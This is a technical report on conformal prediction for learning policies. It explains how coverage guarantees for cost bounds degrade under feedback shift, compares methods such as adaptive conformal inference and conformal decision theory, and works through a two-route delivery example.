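# Conformal coverage for policies that keep learning after deployment

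## What does a conformal bound promise, and why does learning break the promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error margins around a model's predictions. It uses a record of past errors to compute a bound, or a set of possible outcomes, that a new outcome falls within with a probability the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, and much of its appeal is that it assumes little. The model can be poor, the sample can be small, and the data's distribution can be unknown. It does require past and new data to be interchangeable.

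That assumption is hard to satisfy for a system that acts and then learns from the results. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that when a system chooses its own next data point, it shifts the data distribution, and these shifts can accumulate until standard error margins fail.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, where the context is whatever the system observes before it acts. An episode is one complete use of the policy, ending in an observed cost. A cost bound is a number that an episode's cost should not exceed, with a stated probability. An episode whose cost exceeds the bound is a miss.

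### From past episodes to a bound

The version of the method that practitioners use most is split conformal prediction. In the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score, a number that grows as an outcome becomes more unusual. For a cost bound the score can simply be the cost. If a model predicts the cost, the score can be the amount by which the real cost exceeds the prediction, provided that the model learned from other data.
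2. Compute the score of each of n past episodes, the calibration data.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. This score is the conformal quantile.
4. Use the quantile as the bound for the next episode, adding back the model's prediction if step 1 subtracted one.

With 99 calibration episodes and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest cost. With eight or fewer episodes, the position is past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite.

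This guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Data are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are the cards in a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. If the 99 calibration costs and the next cost are exchangeable and no two are equal, the next cost is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration cost exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 costs, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

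The 90% is an average over the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new episode. For any one calibration set, the bound's true coverage is a single number that may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent episodes without ties, this number follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a team that calibrates once and keeps the bound for a year may well have 87% coverage all year. The average also runs over contexts and actions, so a bound can miss often on one action if it misses rarely enough on another to keep the average at 90%.

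### Two routes

A delivery vehicle can take a cautious route or a fast one. The cautious route has a cost drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The fast route saves time, which is not included in the cost. It ends in a breakdown with probability 0.3, for a cost of 10. Otherwise, its cost is drawn from the same uniform distribution. The context is always the same.

The old policy takes the fast route 10% of the time, and breakdowns make up 3% of episodes. The other 97% have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bound q below 1 therefore holds with probability 0.97q, so 90% coverage requires a bound near 0.93. Learning then raises the share of fast trips to 80%.

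| | Old policy | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fast trips | 10% | 80% |
| Episodes that cost 10 | 3% | 24% |
| Coverage of the 0.93 bound | 90% | about 70% |
| Average cost | 0.785 | 2.78 |

Learning changed the mix of trips, but neither route has changed. The old bound always held on 93% of cautious trips and only 65% of fast ones, which averaged 90% under the old mix of nine cautious trips to one fast trip.

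One could therefore keep a separate bound for each route. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works when there are only a few groups, and the bounds stay valid however the mix of routes changes. But a route may have too little data. A log of 99 old episodes holds about ten fast trips, and with fewer than nine, the bound for the fast route is infinite. When contexts vary continuously, no method can give useful coverage in every context without further assumptions.

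### Correcting for one change of policy

Another remedy is to keep the whole calibration set and reweight it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. In the two-route example, the input is the action, and the shift is the change of policy. The weight of an old episode is its policy ratio, the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a fast trip and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for a cautious one. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that these ratios, scaled to sum to one, are exactly the right weights if a single fixed policy collected all the old data.

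The rank argument still works after the policy changes, but the episodes are no longer equally likely to be the newest. Imagine the 100 episodes in a pile, with nothing to mark which came last. If the policy had not changed, each would be the newest with probability 1/100. After the change, this probability is proportional to the episode's policy ratio, because every other factor is the same for all arrangements and cancels. A fast trip is 36 times as likely as a cautious one to be the newest. The corrected bound weights each episode by its policy ratio and takes the smallest value with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The coming episode's cost is not yet known, so its weight is included as if that cost were infinite.

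A typical log has 89 cautious trips and ten fast ones, three of which broke down. Their weights sum to about 100, and an upcoming fast trip adds 8. Trips that cost at most 1 carry only 70% of the total weight of 108, and the three breakdowns bring the share to 93%, so the corrected bound is 10.

A bound of 10 is useless as a forecast, because no trip can cost more than 10. But it is correct, because when 24% of trips cost 10, any smaller bound would fail on at least 24% of trips, more than the 10% allowed. The jump from 0.93 to 10 still gives the team information about the new policy.

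The correction can be gentler on real measurements. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a deliberately skewed test set. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the skewed points. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more from split to split because the intervals depended mostly on a few heavily weighted points. They measure this effect by an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the log above it is about 15, so 99 episodes from the old policy are about as useful as 15 from the new one.

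The correction works only if the old policy gave some probability to every action that the new one takes, because otherwise the ratio does not exist. The ratios must also be known or estimated well. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, construct intervals that do not depend on which action the new policy will pick. Their weights are therefore functions of the context and the outcome, and usually have to be estimated. The paper proves that coverage with estimated weights falls short of its target by at most half the average absolute error in the weights.

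### What continual learning adds

So far, someone could have fixed the date of the move to 80% before collecting any data. A policy that keeps learning differs from this case in two ways.

The ratios 8 and 0.22 correct for a single policy update. After several updates, the log mixes episodes from policies with different shares of fast trips, so there is no longer a single old policy to use in the ratio's denominator. Recalibrating on fresh episodes helps only until the next update, and a policy that updates after every episode never has more than one episode of its own to calibrate on. The analysis in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) starts from the fact that exchangeability fails at every update, because the updated policy draws its trajectories from a different distribution.

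The new policy also depends on the episodes that serve as calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new distribution is fixed in advance, and Prinster and colleagues stress that in that setting it cannot respond to the particular calibration data drawn. A learner's distribution does respond to that data, which this report calls feedback shift and the papers call feedback covariate shift. This shift undoes the cancellation behind the weights, because swapping the newest episode with one from the log might have led the learner to a different policy.

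Suppose the learner starts sending 80% of trips by the fast route only after a log of 99 episodes without a breakdown, in which the fast route appears to cost no more than the cautious one. About one log in twenty is like this (0.97 to the power 99 is 0.049). The calibration data then contain no cost of 10, but 24% of the coming trips will have one. Reweighting cannot help much, since weights can only increase the influence of episodes already in the log. Unless the bound is infinite, which happens when the log has very few fast trips, it lies below 1 and holds at most 76% of the time. The loss of coverage averaged over all possible logs is small, because the policy stays the same after nineteen logs in twenty. But a learner that starts a fresh log every week and waits for one without breakdowns has a 63% chance of getting it within twenty weeks. Valid weights exist for such learners, but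 computing them in their exact general form takes a number of steps that grows factorially with the number of episodes.

### Three guarantees that can come apart

With exchangeable data, one simple procedure serves several purposes, but if the policy keeps learning, a method that achieves one of them may fail at another.

Next-episode coverage is the probability that the bound for a given upcoming episode holds, averaged over calibration data and episodes. This is the original conformal guarantee, and it matters to the person who sends the vehicle out tomorrow. Keeping it after an update requires knowing or estimating how the update changed the distribution, or at least limiting the size of the change.

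Long-run coverage is the fraction of all episodes so far whose bounds held. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves that a rule that adjusts the bound after each hit or miss can reach the target coverage with no assumptions about the data. But good long-run coverage can hide bad individual bounds. On the two routes, a bound of 10 for nine of every ten trips and 0 for the tenth gives long-run coverage of exactly 90%, even though the bound is certain to fail on every tenth trip.

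A limit on average cost constrains the policy itself. In the example, the average rose from 0.785 to 2.78, and a limit of 1 would cap the share of fast trips at 17.5%. Coverage does not depend on the size of a miss. If a breakdown cost 1,000, the 0.93 bound would hold just as often as before, while the average cost of the updated policy would exceed 240. However, the average does not show how much outcomes vary, which is the reason Taufiq and colleagues give for predicting intervals.

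Guo and colleagues also distinguish two strengths of limit on average cost. The weaker one holds on average over everything the learner might have observed. The stronger one caps the probability that the chosen policy's average cost exceeds the limit. Their own method achieves the stronger one only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. In the two-route example, suppose a learner ends up always cautious after 90% of possible histories and always fast after the rest. Its average cost over all histories is 0.785, which is under a limit of 1, but one history in ten produces a policy with an average cost of 3.35.

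## What can be guaranteed in the long run without assumptions about the data?

Long-run coverage survives every kind of learning, because its proof uses no probability at all. The best-known rule that achieves it is adaptive conformal inference, by Gibbs and Candès. Split conformal prediction reads the bound off the calibration scores at a fixed miss rate α. Adaptive conformal inference reads it at a working level αₜ, which moves after every episode:

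αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if episode t was a miss and 0 if it was a hit, meaning its bound held, and γ is the step size, a small positive number. The bound for episode t is the quantile of the calibration scores at 1 − αₜ, so a lower working level αₜ means a higher bound. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each hit raises the level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. One miss offsets nine hits, so the level has no net change when 10% of episodes are misses. If the level falls below 0, the bound is infinite. If it rises above 1, the prediction set is empty and a miss is certain.

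### The proof and its numbers

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once the level is below 0, the bound is infinite, so the next episode cannot miss and the level rises. Each update is smaller than γ, so the level never gets below −γ. The same argument at the other end gives the upper limit.

The second step adds up the updates over T episodes. Each intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, and only the first and last levels remain. Rearranging gives

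(misses ÷ T) − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) ÷ (γT)

The numerator on the right is at most the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁, plus γ. If the level starts at the 10% target and the step size is 0.005, this maximum is 0.905, so the miss rate differs from 10% by at most 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T. With a step size of 0.1, the difference is at most 10/T.

| Episodes | Guaranteed deviation, step 0.005 | Guaranteed deviation, step 0.1 |
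|---|---|---|
| 100 | none (over 100 points) | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 0.1 points |

At the smaller step size, the guarantee after 1,000 episodes allows any miss rate from 0 to 28%. It becomes informative at around 10,000.

The two steps hold wherever the costs came from. The policy may update after every episode on the same outcomes that moved the bound, and it may choose its actions in response to the bound. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds on every run, not just on average. The rule needs to receive a cost after each episode and be allowed to issue an infinite bound. Gibbs and Candès leave open the case in which outcomes arrive late or in large batches.

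The guarantee also covers only the actions that the policy took, so it guarantees almost nothing about rarely chosen ones. It does not apply to any particular episode either. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that guaranteeing coverage at a given time without assumptions about the data would require infinitely wide intervals.

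### Two routes under adaptive conformal inference

Suppose the delivery vehicle's share of fast trips has just jumped from 10% to 80%, while the calibration scores stay fixed, taken from a long log of the old policy, under which 3% of trips had breakdowns. At a working level of 0.1, the bound is 0.93. The bound is at most 1 at any level of 0.03 or higher, and 10 at any lower level.

Under the new policy, the bound of 0.93 fails on about 30% of trips, so the working level at first falls by about 0.001 per trip on average. The fall slows a little as the bound rises towards 1, where 24% of trips still miss. The level reaches 0.03 after about 84 trips and 22 misses, 14 more than a 10% rate allows. The telescoped sum gives the same excess, since (0.1 − 0.03) ÷ 0.005 = 14. The rule never makes up for these extra misses, but their effect on the overall miss rate shrinks as the number of trips grows.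 After 1,000 trips the overall rate is about 11.4%, well below the guarantee's limit of 28%.

From then on, the rule meets its target by alternating between two bounds. A bound of 10 never fails, and one just under 1 fails on the 24% of trips that end in a breakdown. To average 10% misses, the rule must use the low bound on about 42% of trips, since 0.42 × 0.24 is about 0.10. In a typical cycle of ten trips, the bound is near 1 for about four, the last of which is a miss. It is then 10 for about six, while hits bring the level back up to 0.03.

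The record looks right, but every bound in it is either useless or wrong on about one trip in four. The switching between bounds is also unrelated to danger, because the chance of a breakdown is 24% on every trip. The bound drops only because the last few trips went well.

Fresh calibration data would not stop the bound from alternating. If the log contained 24% breakdowns, the working level would settle near 0.24 instead of 0.03, but coverage would still jump from 76% to 100% at a bound of 10, so no bound holds on exactly 90% of these trips. A cautious team would keep the bound of 10 and accept 100% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference rules this out, because its guarantee limits the deviation from the target in both directions. A long run of covered trips keeps raising the level until the bound is low enough to fail.

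The cost jumps unusually sharply in this example, but the problem is more general. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study a closely related rule that moves the bound itself in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. They prove that with a constant step size, even when every episode is an independent draw from one distribution, the coverage of the individual bounds is 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often. A small step size makes these extremes rare but does not remove them.

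### Choosing the step size

A larger step size shortens the recovery and tightens the guarantee, but it also makes the bound swing more sharply. In the two-route example with a step size of 0.1, a single miss at a level of 0.03 lowers the level to −0.06, and the bound is infinite for the next six trips.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts they saw. They also analysed a simplified setting in which the environment moves at random between hidden states. In that setting, the best step size is proportional to the square root of how far the right level moves per episode on average. If an update shifted the right level by 0.07 once every 1,000 episodes, their formula would give about 0.012. This is only a rule of thumb for a learning policy, because the analysis assumes that the bounds and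 the actions don't affect how the environment changes.

Their first test was on stock prices. They predicted the squared daily return from the previous 1,250 trading days and aimed for 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept coverage over two-year windows within the range that chance alone would produce. Stock prices do not react to a forecaster's intervals, so the test covered data that drifts on its own, which is an easier case than a policy that shifts its own data.

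### What later methods repair

The most direct improvement is to let the data choose the step size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), which runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference in parallel, each with its own step size. A copy loses weight exponentially as its errors accumulate, and at every episode the method picks one copy at random according to the weights. It always shares a small part of the total weight equally among the copies, so one with a large step size can regain weight soon after an abrupt change. An earlier scheme, AgACI, gives old and recent errors similar importance, which works well under steady drift but can make it slow to react to a jump.

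The same paper addresses a 2022 criticism by Bastani and colleagues that adaptive conformal inference may reach its target by overcorrecting in alternate directions, without ever finding the right level. Gibbs and Candès report experiments in which DtACI does not behave this way. But their account assumes that coverage changes continuously with the level, so that a right level exists. With the two routes, no right level exists, so no choice of step size can find one.

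Alternating between an empty set and a full one satisfies the long-run guarantee, so *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also scores each bound by its distance from the cost. With a 10% target, each unit by which the cost exceeds the bound adds 0.9 to the score, and each unit by which the bound exceeds the cost adds 0.1. Regret is the total score minus that of the best constant bound in hindsight. For the vehicle's new policy, a constant bound of 10 scores about 0.72 per trip, and alternating between 10 and 1 scores about 1.25. The alternation's regret therefore grows by about half a unit per trip, although its miss rate is on target.

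The method keeps regret low over every stretch of time simultaneously, short or long. It starts a new bound-adjusting rule at each episode, gives each rule a limited lifetime, and averages the active ones, weighted by performance. The proven limits are loose. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the regret limit is lower than the worst score arithmetically possible only for stretches longer than about 2,800 episodes. The coverage guarantees are also weaker than 1/T. For the building-block rule, the coverage error shrinks roughly as the fourth root of 1/T.

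The measured results are better. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested 4,227 daily time series with a tree-based forecaster and a 90% target, and measured coverage in the worst window of 20 predictions in each series. On average, coverage in that window missed the target by 21 percentage points with their method, 31 with an earlier version of DtACI and 47 with ordinary split conformal prediction. An error of 21 points is still large, and low regret does not rule out unsafe bounds. On the two routes, for example, a bound of 9.99 scores almost as well as one of 10 but fails at every breakdown.

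Conformal PID control is based on the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in thermostats and cruise control. Its first part, quantile tracking, updates the bound itself instead of the level, so a series of misses raises the bound by a few steps and never makes it infinite. In forecasts of Amazon's share price with large step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that quantile tracking and adaptive conformal inference both stayed close to 90% coverage, but adaptive conformal inference did so by frequently issuing infinite sets. With a step size of 1, the vehicle's bound would climb from 0.93 to 10 in about 65 trips and then hover around 10. It would still fall below 10 on about 42% of trips, and every breakdown on those trips would be a miss.

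The second part reacts to the running total of excess misses and extends the guarantee to scores without an upper limit. The third, called a scorecaster, is a separate model that predicts where the next bound should be. They tested the combination on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During a ten-week stretch of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official ensemble forecast missed eight times and the corrected forecast missed three times. The scorecaster was trained on the ensemble's errors in other states.

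The long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster whose predictions stay within the known range of the scores. This makes the third part attractive for a learning policy, since a team usually knows that an update is coming and how the share of each action will change. A scorecaster with this information could raise the vehicle's bound to 10 on the day of the update and avoid most of the 14 extra misses. But a poor scorecaster does harm, and when the errors contain no predictable pattern, the extra model only adds noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues advise designing it as carefully as the forecaster.

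Decaying step sizes address the endless swings. For the rule that moves the bound itself, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that long-run coverage still converges to its target on any sequence of outcomes if the step shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, where t counts the episodes. They also prove that if the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, the bound converges to the correct quantile, and for continuous scores the coverage of each bound approaches 90%.

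In experiments on electricity demand and on images, a constant step gave steadier coverage than the decaying step over windows of 1,000 predictions. This happened because the constant step overcorrected after a chance run of misses, producing very wide intervals that could not miss. However, its individual intervals were far less stable.

If a policy keeps learning, a shrinking step makes the bound slower to adapt to each later change. With the step size t^(−0.6), scaled to costs that run up to 10, the bound needs roughly 140 trips to climb to 10 if the vehicle's policy changes at trip 100. If the same change comes at trip 10,000, the bound needs about 1,700 trips, and about a quarter of those trips miss. The team can reset the step to a larger value and keep the guarantee as long as resets are rare enough, but a policy that updates all the time leaves no quiet period in which the step could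 shrink. Even when the policy has stopped changing, the bound on the two routes converges to 10 but stays just under it on about 42% of trips.

All these methods keep each old calibration error as computed by the prediction model in use at the time. Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute these errors in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*. Whenever a new outcome arrives, their method refits the model and computes what the error on each past episode would have been if the model had learned from all the other episodes in the current window. Done directly, this takes a number of operations proportional to the fourth power of the window's length. For linear smoothers, which are models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, a shortcut reduces this to the square of the length.

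The resulting intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target, and the long-run guarantee carries over from adaptive conformal inference. Recomputing errors corrects for a stale prediction model, but that is only part of the problem for a learning policy. It cannot change which actions the old policy took, so a log with ten fast trips still has ten after the errors are recomputed.

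### What enforcing long-run coverage costs

Tighter control of the long-run miss rate makes individual bounds worse, and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) calculate by how much in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They require a method to keep its miss rate over the first T episodes within κ/T^β of the target, for every T and any sequence of outcomes. Here κ is a constant, and a larger exponent β, between 0 and 1, makes the requirement tighter. They compare the method with an ideal rule that knows the distribution and whose every bound has exactly the target coverage, counting the episodes on which only one of the two misses.

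The theorem applies to independent episodes from one distribution, with continuous scores. The smallest achievable number of disagreements grows like √T when β is at most 1/2, and like T^β when β is larger. Any method has at least √T growth because it has to learn the distribution from past data. The requirement therefore increases the growth rate only when it is strict enough that β exceeds 1/2.

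Even an ideal rule has lucky and unlucky runs. With a 10% target, its number of misses after 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.1 keeps the number of misses within 10 of the target, however long the record, but the ideal rule's standard deviation exceeds 10 after about 1,100 episodes. A method that stays this close to the target has to override good bounds to correct for luck. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where the number of disagreements grows in proportion to T, so a fixed share of the bounds must differ from the ideal ones for as long as the method runs.

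Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction until one more miss would break the requirement, and then issues a set containing every outcome. If one more hit would break it, the method issues an empty set, which forces a miss. Adaptive updates with decaying steps do worse under the same requirement, and their disagreements grow in number like T to the power (1 + β)/2.

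Forcing a miss makes little sense when a miss means an unexpected breakdown. According to the paper, the limits on excess misses and excess hits may differ, and the looser of the two then sets the rate. A team that caps only the excess misses therefore loses no more than the √T it would lose to learning anyway. For most safety purposes this one-sided version is the better choice, and on the two routes it would let the bound stay at 10.

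The theorem does not cover a policy that changes. After such a change, the split conformal baseline is the part that adapts slowly, because it weights all past data equally. If the vehicle's policy changed after 10,000 trips, the pooled 90% quantile would stay below 1 for another 5,000 trips. With κ = 0.5 and β = 1/2, the method would allow about 50 excess misses, which would accumulate in about 250 trips, and would then begin to insert infinite bounds.

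### Adjusting the decision instead of the bound

A bound that alternates between useless and unsafe is a poor guide to action, so one can apply the same kind of update to the action directly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, introduce a number λ that sets how aggressive the decisions are, and adjust it after each one:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the loss from decision t (scaled between 0 and 1), ε is the acceptable average loss, and η is the step size. The update makes the next decision more cautious after a loss above ε, and it doesn't use a prediction set.

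The telescoping argument works again, but something has to stop λ from falling forever. With prediction sets this comes for free, because the set of all outcomes never misses. With decisions it takes an assumption, which they call eventual safety. There must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the environment does. The average loss up to any time T ≥ K is then at most

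ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe) ÷ η + K) ÷ T

In the two-route example, λ can be the share of fast trips, and the limit can be an average cost of 1 (0.1 after scaling). The cautious route never costs more than 1, so it meets the assumption with λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. Starting from the old share of 10% with a step size of 0.01, the average cost is guaranteed to be at most 1 + 110/T, or 1.11 after 1,000 trips. A breakdown lowers the share of fast trips by 0.9 points, and an ordinary trip raises it by about 0.05 points. These changes balance at about 17.5%, the highest share within the limit. If the fast route's breakdown rate doubled to 0.6, the share would drift down to about 9%, even if nobody noticed the change.

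The cautious route serves as a fallback policy, an existing policy whose risk is accepted as within the limit. That risk must stay within the limit in every environment that could arise, not just on average. If the cautious route became dangerous, the guarantee would no longer hold.

A bound on the average also allows a long run of high costs after a long run of low ones. Suppose the fast route has no breakdowns for 10,000 trips. λ rises a little on every trip and ends at about 5, although any value above 1 already means taking the fast route every time. When breakdowns return at the old rate of 0.3, λ needs about 1,700 trips to come back down to 1. The vehicle takes only the fast route on those trips, at an average cost of 3.35, yet the overall average stays below 1. Capping λ at 1 prevents this delay, and the proof still holds because the cap can only make decisions more cautious.

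Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy square among pedestrians recorded on video, with a target distance of two metres. The robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of the four step sizes, but collided at the smallest. A planner that avoided the prediction sets of adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting. One wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge the sets until the robot had nowhere to go, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it while it stood still. Even in the successful runs, the robot using the first method came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, because the two-metre target applies to the average distance over the whole crossing. The comparison covers only one scene.

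## What can be promised for the next episode after an update?

No method can guarantee coverage for the next episode without some limit on how far that episode may differ from the calibration episodes, although long-run coverage needs no assumptions about the data.

### Why a limit is necessary

If a deterministic method guarantees 90% next-episode coverage for every possible joint distribution of past and future costs, and costs never exceed 10, its bound must always be 10. Suppose the log contains 99 trips that each cost less than 1. One possible environment produces exactly this log with certainty, followed by a trip that costs 10. The guarantee must hold in that environment too, so the bound must be 10. The same reasoning applies to every other log. If costs have no upper limit, the bound must be infinite. Randomizing the bound barely helps, because the method must still issue the useless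 bound at least 90% of the time.

The argument holds even if the environment is not hostile and does not see the bound. It assumes that the promise must hold for every joint distribution and that the method is not given the true one. The conclusion fails without the second assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that a method given the joint density of all the data can reach its target under any distribution by weighting every ordering of the data by its probability.

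A team that updates a policy does not know what each route costs, but it knows the old and new probabilities of taking each one. If the costs of each route stay the same, limiting the change in the policy also limits the change in the costs the policy incurs.

### Limiting the shift in probability

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For any bound the calibration produces, "the cost is at or below this bound" is an event, so its probability, the coverage, can fall by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions. Correia and Louizos (2025) state this result in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

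On the two routes, the probability of a breakdown rises from 0.03 to 0.24 when the share of fast trips goes from 10% to 80%. No other event's probability changes by more, so the distance is 0.21 and the guaranteed coverage is 69%. The old bound of 0.93 holds on about 70% of trips.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a coverage bound that holds for any joint distribution of the episodes, even if the old episodes come from different distributions. For each old episode, they swap it with the new one and measure the total-variation distance between the distributions of the score sequence before and after the swap. The loss of coverage is at most the average of these distances. The proof follows the rank argument. If the episodes were exchangeable, each old one would be as likely as the new one to have an unusually high score. Without exchangeability,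 the two probabilities differ by at most the distance for that swap.

For independent episodes, the paper bounds the swap distance by 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two episodes' distributions. With d = 0.21 the bound is 0.376, which would guarantee only about 52% coverage. The bound is loose here, since the actual swap distance on the two routes is 0.21, and the theorem again gives 69%.

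The guarantee also depends on whether the team compares full records of route and cost or only the costs. The share of fast trips rose by 0.7, so the distance between full records is 0.7 and the guarantee is 20%. Comparing only the costs raises the guarantee to 69%, but this requires knowing the breakdown rate. A team that knows only the change in shares can guarantee only 20%.

That is enough for small updates. If the share of fast trips goes from 10% to 15%, the probability of any event changes by at most 0.05. Calibrating for 95% instead of 90% gives a bound of 0.98 and guarantees at least 90% coverage after the update. The actual coverage is 93.5%. Once the shares move by 10 points, this approach requires calibrating for 100%, which makes the bound infinite.

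### How small losses add up

If the team raises the share of fast trips by 5 points at a time and never recalibrates, each update moves the cost distribution by only 0.015, but after 14 updates it has moved the full 0.21.

| Updates since calibration | Share of fast trips | Distance | Guaranteed coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.03 | 87% | 87.2% |
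| 6 | 40% | 0.09 | 81% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.15 | 75% | 76.1% |
| 14 | 80% | 0.21 | 69% | 70.5% |

Adding up the changes from each update gives an upper limit on how far the policy has moved, but this limit can be too pessimistic. A policy that goes from 10% to 80% and back to 10% has returned to its starting point, so it is better to compare the current policy directly with the one that produced the calibration data.

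Giving recent episodes more weight slows the build-up. Barber and colleagues weight an episode from k episodes ago by ρᵏ, where ρ is slightly below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per episode and the episodes are independent, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). Suppose the share of fast trips climbs evenly from 10% to 80% over 1,400 trips. The cost distribution then moves by 0.00015 per trip, and with ρ = 0.99 the loss never exceeds 3 points. The drawback is that the log never counts for more than about 100 trips, however long it gets. The climb must also follow a preset schedule, because if the learner sets the share from past outcomes, the episodes are no longer independent and the formula does not apply.

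The same weights limit the coverage lost to an abrupt change of any size. The loss is at most ρᵏ after k new episodes, so with ρ = 0.99 the bound falls below 10 percentage points after about 230 episodes and below 5 after about 300.

Barber and colleagues tested these weights with a 90% target on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. A harder test used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the 2020 presidential vote elsewhere. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0% when counties with similar demographics got more weight, and to 84.0% when the prediction model used the weights too. It stayed below the target because the test counties were still too different from the Eastern ones. The forecasts did not affect the data in either test.

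A cost bound depends only on events of the form "the cost is at most q", while total variation accounts for every event. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In one of the paper's examples, the total-variation bound guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound supports 90% coverage in large samples. For the two routes, both distances are 0.21, so the guarantee is the same.

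### Limiting the policy ratio

Losing a few percentage points of coverage is a serious problem when misses must be rare. If the target miss rate is 1%, a distance of 0.05 allows a miss rate of up to 6%.

If an update makes no action more than b times as likely as it was under the old policy, and the costs of each action have not changed, then any set of episodes is at most b times as likely as before. This includes the set of episodes that miss, so the miss rate can grow at most b-fold. Calibrating at a miss rate of α/b therefore keeps the miss rate after the update at or below α.

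If the share of fast trips goes from 10% to 15%, b is 1.5 and the team calibrates at a miss rate of 6.7%. The bound is 0.96 and the true coverage is 91.9%, slightly less conservative than with the total-variation correction. If the share jumps to 80%, b is 8 and the calibration miss rate is 1.25%. Breakdowns make up 3% of the old log, which is more than 1.25%, so a long log gives a bound of 10, the smallest that works. The total-variation correction can only give an infinite bound here.

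The correction requires estimating an extreme quantile, so the bound is finite only with at least b/α − 1 calibration episodes, which is 79 in this case.

The value of b grows very quickly with episode length because an episode's ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. A policy that makes some actions 5% more likely at every step can reach a ratio of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, over 100 steps.

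| Steps per episode | Largest possible ratio | Calibration miss rate for a 10% target | Fewest calibration episodes for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 6.1% | 16 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.87% | 114 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.076% | about 1,300 |
| 200 | about 17,300 | 0.0006% | about 173,000 |

To keep the ratio below 2 over 100 steps, the policy could change by only about 0.7% per step.

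However, the largest ratio can be far larger than the ratio of a typical episode. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new one picks the first with probability 52.5%. An episode reaches the largest ratio, 131, only if it takes the first action all 100 times, which almost never happens. Only about 2.3% of episodes under the new policy have a ratio above 3. The team can count these as misses and calibrate at 2.5%, which gives a miss rate of at most 2.3% + 3 × 2.5% = 9.8%. This takes 39 calibration episodes, compared with about 1,300 when calibrating with the largest ratio.

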